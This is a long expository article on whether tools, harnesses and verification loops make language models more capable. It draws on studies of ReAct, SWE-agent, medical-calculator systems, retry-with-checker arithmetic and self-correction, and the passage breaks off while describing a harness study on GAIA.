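# Do Tools and Orchestration Make a Language Model More Capable? The Evidence on Wrappers, Harnesses and Specialised Systems

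## The bare model, the wrapper and what counts as a gain

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest models and sell access to them, and many more companies build products on top of them. These products combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, prewritten instructions, a search engine, a legal or medical database, a program that runs code, or a routine that tests an answer before it is used. A product that consists mostly of such components around another company's model is called a wrapper, usually disparagingly.

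The claim that tools and orchestration make a model more capable can mean that the whole system does better than the model alone, or that an elaborate system does better than a simple one with the same model inside. A product may beat the model alone by thirty points on some test and still do no better than fifty lines of code around the same model, but people often quote the thirty points as if they established both claims.

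### What a model does alone, and what a harness adds

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. From the weights and the text so far, the network computes which fragment of text should come next, appends it, and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The *bare model* is the language model answering from its trained weights alone, with no tools, retrieval or repeated attempts. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which still counts as bare because the reasoning uses nothing outside the network.

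A bare model can write a correct database query but cannot send it to a database. It can write out a long division, but it produces the digits the same way it produces prose, by predicting the next fragment of text, and some of them come out slightly wrong. It has no access to the results of this morning's blood test unless someone has pasted them into the input.

The *harness* (some sources say "scaffold") is the software that builds the model's input, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. It works in a loop, building each input from standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, which may include a request in an agreed format, such as a query to run. The harness checks the request, runs it, adds the result or error message to the record, and calls the model again. The run ends when the model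 returns a final answer or a limit on steps, time or money is reached. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems, that the model only proposes actions, which the harness may reject or repair before running them.

A *minimal harness* is a simple loop that gives the model a command line and little else. Larger harnesses keep files and notes between steps, and may start a *subagent*, a separate model run that does part of the task for the main run. They may also include *skills*, which are written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that are loaded when a task calls for them.

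*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop that is still in use. It had Google's PaLM-540B model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with each result fed back into the input. For questions of fact, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish. The results were mixed. The loop scored 60.9% on verifying claims, against 57.1% for a plain prompt with no tools, but it did slightly worse on questions that need facts from several pages, with 27.4% against 28.7%. It did far better in a text-based game, where it beat systems trained specially for the task by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes that success to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thought and action in itself.

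Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced the idea that software for models deserves its own interface design. They kept the model fixed and redesigned the tools it used to repair faults in real software projects. An ordinary command line suits people, who can skim the output and ignore parts of it, but every line takes up room in a model's input. The researchers therefore built a file viewer that shows at most 100 lines at a time, a search command that returns at most 50 results and requests a narrower query if there are more, and an editor that discards any edit that breaks the code's syntax.

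### One patient, one layer at a time

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that illustrates the layers. A 47-year-old man in an emergency department has diabetes and high blood pressure and takes atorvastatin. His electrocardiogram is normal, but his level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is more than three times the upper limit. His doctor wants a HEART score, which gives zero to two points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high.

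The bare model can explain what a HEART score is, but it cannot compute a patient's score if his records are in the hospital's database. If someone pastes in a note with all the facts, the model has to find the right values, recall the formula and do the arithmetic in one pass. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) separates these three steps. Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,100 such notes covering 55 medical calculators. When asked directly, it got 14% right.

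The simplest layer is the prompt. An instruction to reason step by step raised the same model to 31.6%, and a worked example raised it to 62.7%. Neither prompt adds facts about the patient. The example presumably helps by showing the method and the expected form of the answer, which is a little like giving the model the formula.

*Retrieval* means finding documents or records and placing them in the model's input. For medical calculations, these can include the calculator's specification and the patient's data. Krohn-Grimberghe appended each calculator's specification to the prompt, and the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Further instructions on how to proceed added half a percentage point. Retrieving the patient's data is harder. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a hospital database to query, a web search and a Python tool, then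 posed vague questions of the sort a doctor might ask, without naming a calculator. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of them at the calculations, retrieved 71% of the data items it needed and got 34% of the calculations right. GPT-5 used the Python tool only 0.06 times per task on average, which shows that models don't always use the tools they are given. These were the models of late 2025, and newer ones may well use tools more often.

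The calculator comes next. It is an *exact program*, meaning software, such as a solver, simulator or proof checker, that follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. In Zhong's system, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B reads the note and fills in a form, and code computes the score. This system reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for the same fine-tuned model without the code. An earlier comparison, *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, tested retrieval, a general code interpreter and purpose-built calculators. The purpose-built calculators helped most, with errors falling from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for Llama.

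Our patient still gets the wrong score. He takes atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, so he very probably has high cholesterol, but the model didn't infer this. The code therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and returned 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so his treatment might not have changed, but the test counts the answer as wrong. Exact code can also be incorrect. Another of Zhong's calculators looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and converted the dose of the wrong steroid, a mistake it will make every time the drug is hydrocortisone.

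The last layer is a *verification loop*, which checks an answer and sends it back for another attempt if it fails. Zhong and colleagues used one to build the calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote each program, the system ran it on eight known cases, and mismatches went back to GPT-5.5 for up to four rounds of repair. When given correct inputs, the finished programs were right on 94.9% of cases with both repair and retrieved rules, compared with 74.5% with neither. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from repair and how much from the rules.

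Checks can also cover missing information about the patient. Real notes leave things out, and a system that treats missing facts as normal will underestimate some risks. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a small model mark each fact as present, absent or unknown, with a quotation from the note as evidence, and had code work out which scores remained possible. If a patient has 2 points and the troponin result is missing, the total may be anything from 2 to 4, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the code asks the doctor for the result. At 0 points, the missing result cannot change the risk category, so the code doesn't ask. Across 1,200 synthetic cases, treating missing facts as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.1% for the design that checked for them.

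Vera Zúñiga also ran a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a plain loop where it could freely question the doctor and use the calculator. It chose the right category in 99.6% of cases, compared with 99.4% for the system that divided the work. The divided system did better when the simulated doctor gave unreliable answers, by 87.0% to 83.5%, and it never asked a pointless question. The plain loop did better with messy notes. The calculator and the questions clearly matter, but it is much less clear that dividing the work around them improves accuracy once the model is strong enough.

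### From thin wrapper to specialised system

A *thin wrapper* is a product that adds a prompt and an interface to someone else's model. A *specialised system* adds domain tools, exact programs, specialist data or checks to a general-purpose model. In the patient's case, a web page that pastes his note into a well-phrased prompt is a thin wrapper, while Zhong's pipeline of retrieved rules, tested code and a fine-tuned reader is a specialised system.

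The words mark the ends of a range, with no sharp boundary between them. Krohn-Grimberghe's intervention was only a page of text in the prompt, yet it brought a larger gain than moving from Zhong's fine-tuned model to coded calculators, which took much more engineering. The two studies used different models, so the gains are not exactly comparable, but the amount of engineering in a product is evidently a poor guide to how much it adds. The thin end of the range also changes as companies that train models put search and code execution into their own chat products, so a feature that once made a product special may now come with the model's subscription.

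### Four things that studies call "the model"

A gain is a difference between two scores, so the baseline matters as much as the system's own score. The simplest baseline is the model with no tools, which shows whether the whole system beats the bare model. A minimal harness is harder to beat, and a gain over it gives some evidence about the system's more elaborate parts. Buyers will more often care about the gain over the vendor's own chat product, including its search and code tools, because they would otherwise use that. A developer who already has a working system will want to compare it with a rival harness.

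Yang and colleagues' results show how far the choice matters. All four rows below use GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 software repairs.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task | SWE-agent's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from retrieved files, no actions | 2.67% | $0.13 | 15.3 points |
| Command line, no worked demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 | 10.7 points |
| Command line with a demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 | 7.0 points |
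| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 | |

All three gains are correct. The largest is measured against a baseline that was not quite a bare model, because a search program had already picked out the relevant files.

The measured gain from Zhong's medical system varies even more with the baseline. The system scored 86.7%, which is 73 points above Qwen3-8B when asked directly, 24 points above the same model when given a worked example, and half a point above a figure that other researchers had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a loop with Python. Zhong and colleagues say the half point is not evidence of an advantage. The most useful addition to their comparison would be a run in which GPT-5.5, which wrote the calculators, answers the questions itself with a code tool.

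To test the vendor's product, Krohn-Grimberghe took the 198 notes that GLM-4.6V got wrong even with the specification and gave them, with the same specification, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking with search and tools switched on. It solved 140. If it also solved every note the weaker model solved, it would score about 95% on the full test, and a specialised system built on a small model would score lower. The two systems differ in both model and software, but a buyer choosing between them faces both differences too.

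Baselines can also be mislabelled. Krohn-Grimberghe's supposedly plain GLM-4.6V scored 51.9%, while its successor GLM-4.7 scored 36.0% on a subsample. The two ran in different harnesses, both with Python available, and he suspects that the older model had been using it unnoticed. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that gains depend on the baseline in their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of models tested in several harnesses. They measured everything against one general-purpose harness, and remark that many of the others would have looked spectacular against a baseline with no tool calls.

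### Kinds of gain, and what they cost

Papers most often report a gain as a higher score, but a harness may instead give the same score for less money. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, a harness built for one benchmark matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. Some changes of harness made a model more expensive or worse.

A harness can also reduce failed runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, count how often a run ends normally and produces output the test can grade, whether or not the answer is right. They keep this separate from the task score, which makes sense because a run may finish normally with the wrong answer, or crash after the work is done. In their data, the harness with the best scores for a given model was not always the one with the fewest failed runs. For a company that runs thousands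 of jobs overnight, failed runs may matter as much as the average score.

Some tasks are impossible for the bare model. Without a browser it cannot use a website, and without a connection to the hospital's database it cannot look up a patient. A harness that provides this access produces a real gain, but we learn almost nothing about the harness's quality from the size of that gain, because the bare model always scores zero and any working connection would look like a large improvement. We can judge the harness only by comparing it with another that has the same access.

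All of these comparisons need the computing budget held equal. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a system that makes more attempts will tend to score higher if it has any way to choose among them, and an elaborate harness usually does use more computing. In the ReAct paper, a single run of the loop, with access to Wikipedia, scored 27.4% on one set of questions. Yao and colleagues also ran a reasoning prompt without tools 21 times on the same questions and took the most common answer, which scored 33.4%. In medicine, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found modest improvements from agent systems that used over ten times the tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill) and took more than twice as long. To interpret those improvements, one needs to know whether a plain model with ten times the budget would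 have done as well.

Holding the budget equal is difficult in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave each harness the same tool permissions, resource limits and stopping conditions, then counted the tokens each run used, including failed attempts. Runs with the same limits can still use different numbers of tokens, and a run that used few may have failed early.

### The elicitation gap

Because scores depend on software, the choice of software also affects what we can learn about the model itself from a test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test built from unfamiliar game-like environments, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.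 The second run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. The *harness effect* is the difference in score when the same model does the same tasks in two harnesses, which here is about 37 points.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it could reach in a better set-up. Nobody can measure it directly, because the best possible set-up is unknown. A harness effect gives a minimum for the gap. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% would have underestimated what GPT-6 Astra could do on this test by at least 37 points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute with identifying the problem. It also reports METR's finding that on some tasks differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between model versions. METR therefore treats its own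 measurements as lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that two to three engineer-weeks went into tuning harnesses for two of its models and less time went into the others, so its scores are probably closer to the best possible for some models than for others.

An improved score does not always uncover ability that the model already had. Almost any model would score perfectly with a harness that had the solutions written into it. In August 2026, OpenAI objected to the score ARC Prize had given an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. This rule is workable for a public test but harder to apply to a product, where knowledge of the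 task is often what the customer is paying for. The HEART rule in the prompt, for example, gives the model instructions for scoring the patient but no information about its own abilities.

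## Why tools and checks should help, and why the help may not last

A harness doesn't change the model's weights, so if the whole system beats the bare model, the improvement must come from the surrounding software. That software can help in only a few ways: by computing exactly, supplying facts that the weights lack, testing an answer and asking for another, searching through many attempts, and catching a mistake before later steps build on it. These are good reasons to expect a gain, but each has conditions, and a harness that doesn't meet them may add nothing or do harm.

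### Exact computation and missing facts

A language model does the same amount of computation for each fragment of text, however hard the question. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, infer from this that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from some axioms. No fixed amount of computation can settle every such question. A model that answers with one word takes the same time on all of them, while a solver runs for as long as the problem requires.

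Reasoning models have weakened this argument, because they can write more before answering a harder question. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two versions of planning problems, one with every meaningful name replaced by a random string. The model wrote much more reasoning for the scrambled version and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Exact programs are still cheaper and more consistent.

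Reasoning can't make up for a missing fact. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, gives an example in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview. If someone asks a model without web access when a person was born, and the model doesn't know the date, thinking longer will produce an educated guess at best.

### Trying again with a checker

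Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right 30% of the time, and the harness allows five attempts. A program checks each answer, and the harness returns the first one that passes. With a perfect checker, the system fails only when all five attempts are wrong. That happens 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time, so the system succeeds 83% of the time.

Most checkers are not perfect. A set of software tests, for instance, covers only some of the ways a program can go wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that the checker accepts any given attempt is

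a = pt + (1 − p)f

and the chance that the system returns a right answer within *n* attempts is

(pt / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer in *n* attempts. If the checker accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, then a = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the system succeeds 64% of the time.

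| Checker (model right 30% of the time, five attempts) | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Accepts all right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 64% | 30% | 6% | 68% |
| Accepts half of right answers and no wrong ones | 56% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Accepts half of all answers, right or wrong | 29% | 68% | 3% | 30% |

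A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often is useless. Its accepted answers are right 30% of the time, the same as a single attempt, however many attempts the system makes. Of the two intermediate checkers, the one that is too strict wastes attempts, but with enough of them the system approaches 100%. The one that accepts a fifth of wrong answers can never get the system past 68%, because the loop stops at the first accepted answer, even if it is wrong.

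The formula assumes that every attempt has the same 30% chance of success, whatever happened before. This is usually optimistic, because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance on the other half, which still averages 30%. Five attempts with a perfect checker then succeed 49% of the time, rather than the 83% the formula gives. Feedback can have the opposite effect, because a model that learns what was wrong with its first attempt may do better on the second. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of how models reconsider their reasoning, cites earlier evidence that telling a model where its error is improves the correction.

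Retrying also depends on failed attempts doing no damage. Brown's example is a robot that breaks something and cannot undo it. The robot could try the action in a simulation first, but that test is only as reliable as the simulation.

Search applies the same idea to unfinished answers. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates them, and the harness continues from the best. The scorer makes the same kinds of mistakes as other checkers. *AhaPro* cites work on mathematical reasoning in which extra search brought limited benefit, partly because the scorer ranked candidates wrongly and discarded valid paths.

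### Errors that accumulate

If a task has 50 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the harness catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step is right 99.9% of the time and the task succeeds about 95% of the time. Checks during a long task can therefore help more than their effect on any single step suggests, since here a gain of less than one percentage point per step adds about 35 points to the success rate for the task.

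This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a single uncaught error ruins the task. Models can now go further without help than the calculation might suggest. Corrêa and colleagues tested models without tools, and the models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for an elevator problem. A model that could never revise earlier steps would have to get about 99.7% of steps right to complete a 200-step plan half the time. But reasoning models can revise a plan before they commit to it, and some of these problems repeat the same few actions many times.

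A model acting in a real system can repair only the errors it can detect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined 192 failures in runs of difficult command-line tasks and found that the model itself began the response in 180 of them. It mattered more whether the harness returned the failure in a form the model could use. The PI harness set no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs ended stuck in a command that never finished, with no error message. The OpenHands harness ended a run after several identical failing actions. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending the same incomplete edit. In one of these, Kimi had completed its design but written no code, and the same design passed in two other harnesses. The rule against repetition presumably saved money in hopeless runs, but it also ended some that a better error message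 might have rescued.

### Can a model check its own work?

The simplest way to check a model's answer would be to have the model review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on that year's models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

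Earlier researchers had reported large gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the answer key, which the earlier loops had used to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%, whereas without it the score fell. The key is a perfect checker, so the formula predicts a gain, but anyone who has the key doesn't need the model to answer the questions. On a multiple-choice test, each rejection also eliminates one of the options, so some of the improvement requires no reasoning.

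Other gains came from weak baselines. In a method called debate, copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies debating for two rounds, which took nine responses per question, scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the revision prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

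Later work gives more evidence that models can correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. A range of models with public weights often corrected the errors, including models without special training for long reasoning. Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability. *AhaPro* also describes SCoRe, a method that trains models to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, in which successful behaviour earns a reward. At least some self-correction therefore now happens inside the model, before it gives an answer.

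A second look at the finished answer still seems to help most when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check, one clause at a time. On this task, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On sets of hard reasoning and expert questions, it turned right answers into wrong ones in up to 13% of cases, and the gains were mostly smaller. The strongest model improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on one of these sets. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

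Stav and colleagues did not compare the second look with a majority vote over the same number of answers, so Huang's objection about equal computing still applies. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also found that small models, both reasoning and ordinary, often failed to find the flaws in their own reasoning even when they had the correct answer.

### External verifiers

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that these failures may occur because a language model recalls something that resembles an answer instead of running an algorithm. People hope that models can check themselves because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but that result from complexity theory is about algorithms. If a model works by recall, the difficulty of the problem has little to do with how well it performs. Its training text may also contain many more finished solutions than corrections. When the group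 asked GPT-4 to colour graphs, giving each point a colour so that no two connected points match, it was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Having it criticise its own attempts in a loop gave worse results than no loop, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. In the formula, its *t* was too low and its *f* too high.

Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, has the model propose a plan and separate critics check it. "Hard" critics, such as the plan validator VAL, test correctness against a formal description of the problem. A controller combines the problems they find into the next prompt, and the system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. The model can still judge matters such as style, translate plans into the critics' formats, and help write the critics. Its proposals determine whether the system finds a plan, but the guarantee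 that a returned plan is correct comes from the critics and the accuracy of the description they use.

With VAL as the critic, the system solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, which involves stacking blocks, within 15 rounds. It reached 70% on delivery planning but only about 10% on a version of Blocks World with misleading names. In the same group's tests, GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocks World problems in a single attempt. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model probably kept failing on some problems, although the 34% and 82% figures may come from different samples.

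The first half of the paper's title has not held up. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new planning problems, much harder than the earlier ones, and tested models on them without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, and it still solved 231 when random strings replaced the names. It identified the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, so familiarity may have helped there. In the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the names were replaced.

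The case for outside checking is stronger. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, and without it a user could not have told the valid plans from the invalid ones. The conventional planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

### Gains as equivalent training compute

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It compares *C*, the amount of computing used to train a model, with *C′*, the estimated amount needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the added tool or method. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the addition raised the score on that test as much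 as training with five times the computing would.

One example is a system for school maths problems in which a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a copy trained to judge solutions picked one. This system beat the largest version of GPT-3, which had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so it improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training computing did. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing as one from the small model alone.

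Most of the additions reviewed had a gain above 5, but gains varied greatly between tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and translator, had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical tests but no noticeable gain on translation. Retrieval had a gain of 43 on one text-prediction test and almost none on two others.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. A high gain may only mean that extra training does little for that particular test. One combination of methods had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on a maths benchmark, and they describe some of their estimates as implausibly high. Researchers who introduce a method also tend to choose tests that suit it. More fundamentally, the unit is meaningless for tasks the bare model cannot do at all, such as using a website.

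The unit also gives a rough idea of how long an addition might remain useful. If an addition's gain is 5, a model with five times the training should do as well on that test without the addition as the old model did with it. The addition may still help the new model, and Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefited more.

### The bitter lesson

A well-known source of the argument that such additions will not last is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher that looks back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out in 1997 to a system based on massive search, and the same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks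 replaced hand-designed features. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and always helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computation. The two approaches are compatible in principle, but researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

A harness that prescribes how to plan, how to divide the work and when to reflect looks like another case of building human knowledge into a system. Brown draws this conclusion in the Latent Space interview, where he calls harnesses a crutch and expects scale to make many of them unnecessary. His main evidence is that before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did this when simply given the question, and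 the extra structure often made them worse. He advises developers not to spend six months on something they may have to throw away in six months.

Step-by-step prompting is another example. Davidson and colleagues credited it with a gain of more than 9 on many tests but found smaller gains in data from newer models, and recent models reason at length without the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached the limit of its input, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness, then had to reconsider them when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Another engineer at Anthropic reports that work on prompts and harnesses lifted Claude well above its baseline in web design and application building, and that both efforts then reached a ceiling.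 Sutton describes the same levelling-off, although the engineer responded by designing a new multi-agent structure.

Brown's employer sells models, so it benefits if customers believe that the model is the part that matters. The more important reservation is that Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and a loop that generates many attempts and tests them is a form of search. The chess programs of 1997 also depended on an exact implementation of the rules, and no later advance made the rules unnecessary. Sutton's lesson is therefore a much stronger argument against hand-written advice on how to solve a problem than against a checker that tests whether the solution works.

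Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models might need no elaborate harness, perhaps because they will build their own tools as they go. They think harnesses will more likely stay as important or become more so, but they offer this only as a personal view. Their data cover too short a period to settle the question. Settling it would require measuring whether the gains from harnesses shrink as models get stronger.

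### What training can absorb

Planning is the clearest example of a task that some models can now do without help from tools. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared a pipeline based on formal planning with the bare model. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without the pipeline. A buyer therefore can't conclude from one model's results that planning software is obsolete.

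Models can also learn to choose and handle tools. In Li and colleagues' runs, GPT-6 Astra set explicit time limits on most of its commands in PI, so the lack of a default limit did it little harm. Kimi K3 often sent malformed requests and did best in a harness that kept runs going after errors. A safeguard can therefore be unnecessary for one model and essential for another, so developers would have to test it again whenever they changed models.

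Some records are too recent or too private to train into a model. A model could in principle learn a hospital's files, but it would still lack this morning's troponin result, and the hospital would have good reasons not to put patients' data into a model that other people use. Brown accepts a version of this point and recommends that companies collect their own data and train models on it, because general models will often lack that data and it will stay useful as those models improve.

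A model needs permission to act as well as the ability. However good it becomes, someone has to give it the credentials to order a drug or move money, and that person may reasonably want software that can block a request. Such software may never raise a test score, but it can limit the damage when the model is wrong.

Independent proof is harder to classify, because models are getting better at checking. Even so, Li and colleagues, whose models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the model treated its own check as proof that the work was done. A better model will make this mistake less often. But the same weights produce both the answer and the check, so a misunderstanding that affects one may well affect the other, and the check gives someone relying on the answer little extra reason to trust it. An outside program such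 as a proof checker gives them a separate reason. The model may write that program itself, as GPT-5.5 wrote the medical calculators for Zhong and colleagues, but those calculators were credible because they were tested on cases with known answers.

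## Experiments that change the whole harness and keep the model

The most direct way to measure a harness's effect is to change the harness and keep the model, tasks and limits the same. A test with one model measures the effect only for that model, and another may respond differently. Researchers therefore use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. If the scores are laid out in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness, then apart from luck, differences along a row come from the harness and differences down a column come from the model.

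### Splitting the variation

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the variation in such a grid into four parts. They write the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *s* as

yₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

μ is the average of all the scores. αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction, γₘₕ, is a pair's average minus those three terms, so it measures how much better or worse the model and harness do together than their separate averages would predict. ε is how far a single run's score falls from its pair's average.

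Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all runs gives four sums: *M* for the model, *H* for the harness, *I* for the interaction and *R* for repeated runs. Because the grid is complete, they add up exactly to the total variation. The *harness share* is the part due to the harness and to how well it fits each model:

harness share = (H + I) / (M + H + I + R)

A small example shows the arithmetic.

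| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Average | 55 | 67 | 61 |

The two models' averages are 11 points above and below the overall mean of 61, and the two harnesses' averages are 6 points above and below it. If these effects simply added, model A in harness 1 would score 61 − 11 − 6 = 44. It scores 40, so the interaction is −4 in that cell, and it is +4 or −4 in the other three. The sums of squares are 4 × 11² = 484 for the model, 4 × 6² = 144 for the harness and 4 × 4² = 64 for the interaction. The model therefore accounts for 70% of the variation, the harness for 21% and the interaction for 9%, which makes the harness share 30% when it includes the interaction. With only one run per pair, random variation between runs can't be separated from these three parts.

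The harness share depends heavily on how different the models are. If model B had scored 50 and 54, changing the harness would still move model A by 20 points and model B by 4, but the harness share would be 98%, because the two models would have almost the same average score.

Studies appear to disagree about whether the model or the harness affects scores more, and much of the disagreement comes from which models they compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a coding experiment with three models and three harness set-ups. Changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and which of two models scored higher depended on the harness in six of nine comparisons. The variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses over many benchmarks and found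 the opposite, with a range across models 5.2 times the range across harnesses. The coding experiment used three frontier models of similar strength, so their scores had little room to differ.

### A pre-registered test on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace, reports the largest effect of any controlled study of strong models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Five models answered 139 questions, 53 at the easier Level 1 and 86 at Level 2, three times each, in three harnesses. The first is a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner splits up the task, an actor carries out the pieces and a rater reviews the progress. In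 the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out.

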